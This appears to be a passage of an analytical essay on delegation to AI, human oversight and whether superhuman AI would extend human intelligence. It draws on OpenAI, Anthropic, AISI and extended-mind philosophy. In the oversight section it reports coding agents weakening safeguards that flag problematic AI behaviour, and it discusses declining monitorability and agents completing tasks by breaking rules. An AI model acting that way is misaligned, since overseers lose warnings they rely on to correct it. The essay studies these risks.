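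Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. A company that trained its chatbot to get good ratings might therefore unintentionally train it to encourage dependence. The researchers found signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief in only 0.048% of conversations, but this is probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

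The study accepts that relying on AI can be harmless. Children rightly defer to their parents, and a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if satellite navigation works. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. By this standard, handing most software work to AI is harmless because the work involves few personal values, but at an AI company, software work determines what the next AI will be like.

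### Delegation at OpenAI

OpenAI hands some of its research to AI agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

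OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase might not come only from better models. If researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, they are delegating deliberately, unlike the bank. They also still have to step in often. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had intervened in more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed successfully.

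It is less clear that people can check all this work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of an agent's work. Much of that work may need no checking, such as a long experiment with a one-line result, but knowing which parts can go unchecked takes experience. Kahn also reports that some teams stopped holding office hours because agents now do the troubleshooting. This saves time, but new researchers lose a chance to learn from experienced ones.

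OpenAI describes humans as "still central" to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The researchers interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. People at OpenAI therefore still choose most of the questions and judge the answers, but their lead in choosing questions may be shrinking.

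Academic scientists share the work with AI in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but when they had a specific question, they usually gave it to AI to refine or evaluate. They followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for a clarification, check or correction, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. This is evidence against a general slide into blind approval, because people seem to give more attention to harder tasks. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and their data leave out any checking that scientists did outside the chatbot.

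### Evidence that people need

Too little checking is most dangerous when agents work on the safeguards themselves. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports. Anyone relying on those safeguards afterwards would have seen fewer warnings and might have concluded that things were going well.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts to warn in *Loss of Oversight* that oversight could become harder. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the institute's tests of unreleased models indicate this is happening.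 Many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

This finding makes a lack of warnings less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that today's AI systems usually misbehave. Suppose an agent does something it shouldn't in 1% of tasks, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases and never raises a false alarm. When there is no alarm, the chance that something went wrong is about 0.1%. If the monitor catches only half the cases, the chance is about 0.5%. A manager who sees no alarm can't tell which monitor is in use. The monitor is often another advanced AI that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so the manager may be relying on one AI's opinion of another.

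Informed judgement requires evidence that would look different if something were wrong. A patient who agrees to an operation has not given informed consent if the surgeon left out the main risk, and a board of directors that approves a new model based on faulty monitoring is in much the same position. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. The directors could truthfully say they had no way to know about a particular failure, but they would still be answerable for using a system they knew they couldn't monitor well.

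### Knowing when to stop a machine

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) says its central idea is that people matter more than AI. The 37-page draft aims to keep people in "meaningful control" of superintelligence, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The magazine THE Journal reported that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

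People would have the formal power to stop a model that accepted shutdown, but they would also need to be able to recognise when to stop it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide and shot the plane down, killing both men on board. British investigators found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms.

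Twenty years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted the United States would start a war with so few missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had no more formal power than the Patriot crew, but he understood the machine's weaknesses and had other evidence to compare with its report.

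Microsoft's rule about failing openly might help people in Petrov's position, because people notice when an agent openly fails a task but may not notice when it completes one by breaking a rule. Suleyman has also said that people must be able to control AI in language they understand, according to Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. That is necessary, but people also need an independent way to check an AI's explanation, because a clear explanation can still be false.

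The code also leaves open whether anyone should build superhuman AI. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says the company is working towards extremely capable AI that always serves people, so the code is about how to keep superhuman AI under human control.

### Delegating on purpose

It is often wise to let someone else make a decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people have good reason to follow an authority if doing so helps them act on their own reasons better than deciding for themselves would. Someone who wants to avoid a dangerous drug interaction should trust a pharmacist's software over their own guess. Raz made an exception for cases where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Most people, for example, would want to choose whom to marry even if a machine could choose better.

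By Raz's test, the bank may be right to leave most loans to AI, but it would need to keep checking whether the AI still deserved its trust. If it checked a random 500 of its 10,000 monthly applications, it would expect to find one mistake at an error rate of one in 500, and ten if the rate rose to one in 50. The checks would cost £2,500 a month instead of £50,000. The bank could also plant mistakes among the AI's decisions and count how many its employees caught. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

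Someone also has to keep practicing the skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars around 2000 and brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. It could do this because some people still knew how to navigate that way. An AI company could similarly have some researchers do part of their work without agents. This would slow the company down, and under competitive pressure it might feel unable to accept the delay.

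All these precautions work only if people can recognise a mistake when they look for one. They work for loans because an experienced employee with enough time can tell a good decision from a bad one. With superhuman AI, a reviewer might be unable to tell a mistake from an insight, however carefully the company chose the sample. People who want to decide how much to delegate to such a system, and how to take the work back, would have to make many of those decisions before building it.

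## Whether superhuman AI would still be an extension of human intelligence

People can hand decisions over to AI only if AI is separate from them, and some writers deny that it is. Nobody thinks a woman who adds up her bills on a calculator has handed her finances to a machine. If superhuman AI extended human intelligence in the same way, people who relied on it would still be making their own decisions, but with better minds.

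### Partners and clerks

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reports that he tracked his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. Once, he needed several hours of calculation to make six experiments comparable, then a few seconds to see what they meant. He wanted computers to do the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the answers. He compared this partnership to that of a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive.

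Strictly speaking, Licklider did not consider the computer an extension of a person. He used that description only for older machines, whose operators supplied all the direction. He also described the reverse, "humanly extended machines", in which engineers had tried to automate everything and left people to do the rest.

Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves until 1980. Based on that estimate, he allowed perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

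In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) gave people a more secure role. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer he called the "clerk". The architect draws the walls and moves the building around on its hillside, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

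Engelbart thought people had been enlarging their intelligence in similar ways for centuries. A shepherd who can count has to remember only the number 27, not what each sheep looks like. In his account, the whole system of a trained person with their tools, language and methods becomes more intelligent, and its thinking is "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will". That was a safe assumption in 1962, when computers mostly followed instructions that people had written step by step.

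### From amplification to merging

In 1993 Vinge thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted decision software to take guidance from its users as well as give them answers. He had hoped to show that amplifying people was a clearly safer route to superhuman intelligence than building AI, but admitted he couldn't. He thought amplified individuals would be "a rather sinister elite", with instincts evolution had shaped for deadly competition, and that a creature built from scratch might be much kinder.

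Kurzweil was more confident, predicting in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would merge with their machines and that the result would be "still human", even though it went beyond biology. He considered it human because our species habitually pushes past its limits. He also predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005.

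But machines that had wiped out humanity might have the same habit, so it can't show that people would still be involved. Kurzweil would also have to explain how biological brains could direct the rest of the thinking if they did only a billionth of it.

In *Resisting Reduction* (2017), Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, proposed natural ecosystems as a better model for AI than the singularity. In *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, he called the idea of the singularity a religion, created mostly by people who had solved hard problems with computers. He preferred to think of people and machines as a single system with an "extended intelligence".

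Ito's version depends much less on human control than Engelbart's. In a passage quoted in *The head of the world's top tech lab says songs, mindfulness*, he wrote that it matters more to design systems that play a responsible part in larger systems than to control or even understand them, and he wanted people to "question and adapt our own purpose". This humility makes sense for a forest or a city, which nobody fully controls, but people who adapted their purposes to a superhuman AI they neither controlled nor understood would not be deciding what it was for.

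In an earlier text quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Extended Intelligence*, Ito imagines a vast network of people and machines whose parts are "fungible in many ways". If the parts are interchangeable, the network could become more intelligent as machines replaced its people.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument that tools can be part of a mind. It begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape in their heads in about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, and they often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers count turning the shape on the screen as thinking, because everyone would call it thinking if players did it in their heads.

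Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. They argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook serves the same function as Inga's memory.

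The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily find the information in it, and automatically trusts what he finds. He also wrote each entry down because he consciously accepted it at the time, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this is necessary.

Other philosophers object that using something to think doesn't make it part of the mind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa illustrate the objection with a joke about a pencil that believed 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their conditions for counting something as part of the mind give odd results for AI.

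| Condition | Calculator | AI agent in 2026 | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted whenever relevant | Yes, for arithmetic | By some users | Probably |
| Easily available | Yes, if carried | Usually | If its owner allows it |
| Trusted automatically | Yes | By users who don't check | Probably, as few could check it |
| Information accepted in the past | No, its answers are new | Seldom | Seldom |

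A calculator largely meets the conditions for being an extension of its owner's intelligence. The philosopher Gertler gives the example of a calculator that its owner keeps clipped to her at all times and consistently uses. The owner hasn't accepted in advance that 387 × 46 is 17,802, but the condition of prior acceptance suits stored beliefs better than calculations.

An AI agent is less dependable. In June 2026, the US government withdrew Anthropic's best models for twenty days from people who had relied on them. Clark and Chalmers do allow for short interruptions, since Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep. The condition of trust is more awkward, because a user who carefully checks an agent's work fails it. The agent is therefore more fully part of the mind of a user who never checks.

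A superhuman system could easily meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions of use, access and trust. It could answer any question immediately, and people might trust it automatically because they had lost the ability to check it, like the bank staff who stopped assessing loans. The system would then fit their description better as human judgement declined.

The conditions also leave out who sets the goal. Otto already wanted to see the exhibition when he opened his notebook. A superhuman assistant might suggest the exhibition, supply the address and book the ticket because the museum had paid the company that runs the assistant. Clark and Chalmers mention a waiter who knows a diner's favourite meals and might even hold part of the diner's desires. If the restaurant told this waiter to recommend the fish it needed to sell, a trusting diner would often order it.

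Clark and Chalmers were asking where the mind ends, not who controls it, but they do suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If someone secretly changed the address in Otto's notebook to 51st Street, he would walk to the wrong place. A company that quietly altered an AI its users depended on might therefore be doing something like altering their memories. This is a good reason to give users control over their AI, but it doesn't show that they already have it.

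Joining two things into one system also doesn't settle which of them extends the other. Clark and Chalmers cite the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him at 36 tournaments in a row. Nell may have been part of her husband's memory, but she also had purposes of her own. If a superhuman AI had purposes of its own, a person attached to it could be an extension of the AI, as in Licklider's humanly extended machines.

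### The vacuum cleaner and the robot

Barnett and colleagues think the choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them is a false one. They argue that AI will help workers in the short run, because it still can't do everything, but that fully automatic systems will replace them in the long run. For example, a cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in the room. If robots could clean by themselves, a thousand of them could clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to virtually every job.

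A formula that computer engineers use for a similar problem shows how strong this argument is. If a person has to do a share *h* of the work, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than the person could, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Licklider's record suggests that a person might have to do 15% of the work. A machine ten times faster than the person would make the whole job 4.3 times faster, and a machine a hundred times faster would make it 6.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine could not make the job more than 6.7 times faster, because the person would still be doing the 15%. A competitor that could automate everything would not have this limit.

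But this argument is about work, and deciding what the work is for may take very little time. A hotel manager who tells a thousand robots which rooms to clean still sets the purpose of the cleaning without doing any of it. Full automation would remove human purpose only if competition also made it too slow or too expensive for people to choose the goals.

Drago thinks automation will create demand for its own alternative, much as fast food helps sell weight-loss drugs, because people who fear losing their jobs will pay for tools that help them stay employed. There are more individuals than companies, so the makers of these tools would get feedback from more customers and could improve them faster. The tools might also get cheaper as more were sold, as solar panels did. Drago suggests personal AIs that learn what their owners know and work only for them, and powerful specialised systems like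 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Drago wants people to invest in these tools now, while ordinary customers still have money to spend. If too many people lose their incomes first, he warns, augmentation could become too expensive compared with the alternatives, as nuclear energy did. Even Barnett, one of his opponents, has guessed that there is about a one-in-three chance that within twenty years wages will fall below the level needed to survive. Drago doesn't promise that his approach will work, but argues that Mechanize can't promise that its approach will either.

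The comparison with solar power is imperfect because tools that help workers often run on the same AI models as agents that replace them, whereas making more solar panels did not improve coal plants. A company that sells helpful tools could use what it learns about how people do their jobs to automate those jobs. Specialised systems avoid this problem better than general ones.

Some of what Drago suggests is automation, since a personal AI could negotiate a contract while its owner slept. He seems to care most that ordinary people own AI and decide what it does. This is a better goal than keeping particular tasks for people, because it could still be achieved even if machines became better at all of them.

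### How well people and AI work together

Chess was an early test of Vinge's hope for teams of people and computers. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They won because they were good at using their machines. Since then, chess programs have become so strong that a human partner can rarely improve on their moves.

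In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams beat that standard when the person was better than the AI at the task, and fell short of it when the AI was better. They looked more promising at creating things than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

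It is hard for a person to improve on a better AI. Suppose, for example, that a doctor and an AI each judge whether a bone is broken in 100 X-rays. The doctor is right about 80, and the two disagree about 20.

| | AI right about 90 | AI right about 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 15 | 19 |
| Disagreements in which the doctor is right | 5 | 1 |
| Disagreements the doctor must settle correctly to beat the AI | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

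With the weaker AI, a doctor who knows when to overrule it can raise the team's score from 90 to 95. With the stronger one, even perfect judgement adds only one correct answer, and a single mistake cancels the gain. The doctor is as skilled as before but has much less to contribute.

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected used AI far weaker than today's, so their average is mainly of historical interest. But Ethan Goh and colleagues found the same problem with a better model in a 2024 trial of 50 doctors working through written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors might have done better with training or more trust in the model, but then they would mostly have been agreeing with it.

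In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. This is good evidence that AI helps people, but the experiment did not compare people using AI with AI working alone.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted AI tools. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical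 knowledge.

AI has made people at Anthropic more productive, but they are also the slow part of the process. So far the company has changed what its employees do. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, found few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. These customers may be unusually keen on AI, so other employers may have changed less.

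### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks whether people use Claude for augmentation or automation. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user is learning something, improving a piece of work step by step, or getting feedback. It counts as automation if the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, even if they then ask for changes to the result.

Augmentation and automation are close to even on Claude's website. Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been slightly ahead in the previous edition of the report. By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of use was automation. That share fell sharply in the February data,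 but Anthropic (2026) still describes such uses as far more likely to consist of direct instructions, with less need for human involvement.

The product also affects how people work. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth on the website or in Cowork, a product for office tasks. In Claude Code, which can work for hours by itself, the median session that produced such a piece had a single human prompt. But people sometimes stay involved when the work is valuable. In conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations, Claude wrote more in each reply and users also replied more often.

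These percentages are shares of conversations, so a long agent session counts the same as a quick question. Suppose people have 100 chats that each do ten minutes' worth of work, 53 of them augmentation, and ten agent sessions that each do eight hours' worth, none of them augmentation. Augmentation then makes up 48% of all sessions but only 9% of the work. Its share on the website could stay near half for years while agents took over most of what people use AI for.

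The Index doesn't measure human purpose either. Someone who tells Claude to translate a letter has automated the task but kept full control of its purpose. Discussing with Claude whether to leave a marriage counts as augmentation, even though the person may end up with Claude's opinion in place of their own. A rise in automation would therefore hurt translators, but it would not by itself show that people had lost control.

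Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful or to have a career that still mattered, and just over half hoped that AI would do the tedious parts of their jobs.

### Joining brains to machines

If people are the slow part, engineers could try to make them faster. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 partly so that people could keep up with AI, and in January 2024 the company put its first implant in a human brain. The implant let a paralysed man move a cursor by thinking. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that a brain link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke. He thought a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

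A faster connection between a brain and an AI would not make the person think faster. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human thought and action run at about ten bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. They doubt that an implant would let a healthy person communicate much faster than by talking. Even if an AI linked to someone's brain sent a thousand plans a minute, the person would still need time to understand each one.

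Clark and Chalmers argue that a brain implant that rotates Tetris shapes and a button that rotates them on a screen are equally part of a player's thinking. If they are right, putting an AI inside the skull would not make it more human, and an implant that serves its maker's purposes would be no more an extension of its user than a phone that does the same.

Biological enhancement would improve the human brain itself, but it takes a generation. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about eleven points. A child conceived this way today would reach a research career around 2050, long after most current forecasts for superhuman AI.

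A more radical idea is to copy a person's mind into a computer, where it could run much faster. In 2010 Chalmers thought people would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines. Copying would answer the objection about slowness if the copy was the same person, which nobody knows how to test. Vinge raised the further problem that a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and he wondered what sympathy it could still feel for the person it had once been.

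Enhancement could also leave most people behind. Someone who couldn't afford an implant, or didn't want one, would have little reason to feel safer with a superhuman intelligence running the world just because it had once been a human billionaire.

### An extension by relation or by origin

Superhuman AI would extend human intelligence as a calculator does if people set its goals, could change them, and could stop using it. They need to be able to stop because the AI could act by itself and might act against them. People do rely on things they can't give up, as Otto relies on his notebook and everyone relies on their memory, but a notebook has no aims and does nothing when Otto puts it down. People wouldn't have to be able to do without all help, only to switch to another system or go back to an older one without losing their livelihoods or leaving their country defenceless.

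People might still meet these requirements even if Barnett and colleagues are right about every job. A family with a cleaning robot would never vacuum again, but it could tell the robot to leave the children's drawings on the floor, and could switch it off. Drago's personal AIs could succeed commercially, but if they were so persuasive that their owners stopped forming goals of their own, people might fail to meet the requirements.

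Competition is most dangerous where people have little time to decide. Licklider warned in 1960 that a military commander should not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision, whereas a company president usually had time for briefings. If one company let AI set its strategy and change it every hour, the presidents of rival companies might lose that time too. Competition could also make it too expensive for a company to stop using AI, if going back to human managers would bankrupt it within a year.

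People might then still call AI an extension of human intelligence, but the phrase would describe only its origin, as something people built that learned from human writing. A grown-up daughter has her parents' genes and learned to talk from them, but she isn't an extension of them, because she decides for herself how to live. Kurzweil might be satisfied with such a descendant, and Moravec, who called machines humanity's children, certainly would be. Engelbart's architect wanted help with his own building, so a descendant would not satisfy him.

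It also matters whose intelligence the AI extends. A superhuman system that obeyed one company would extend the minds of the people who ran that company. Everyone else would have as little control over the system as over Vinge's elite, even if it had learned from their own books and emails.

People who say that AI is part of their own minds should accept responsibility for what it does. If a director's AI is an extension of the director, then any fraud it commits is the director's, and blaming the AI would make no more sense than blaming a notebook. This rule is fair to someone who chose the system's goals and could have stopped it, but not to employees who had to use it and could not change its goals, or to a public that never had a chance to refuse it.
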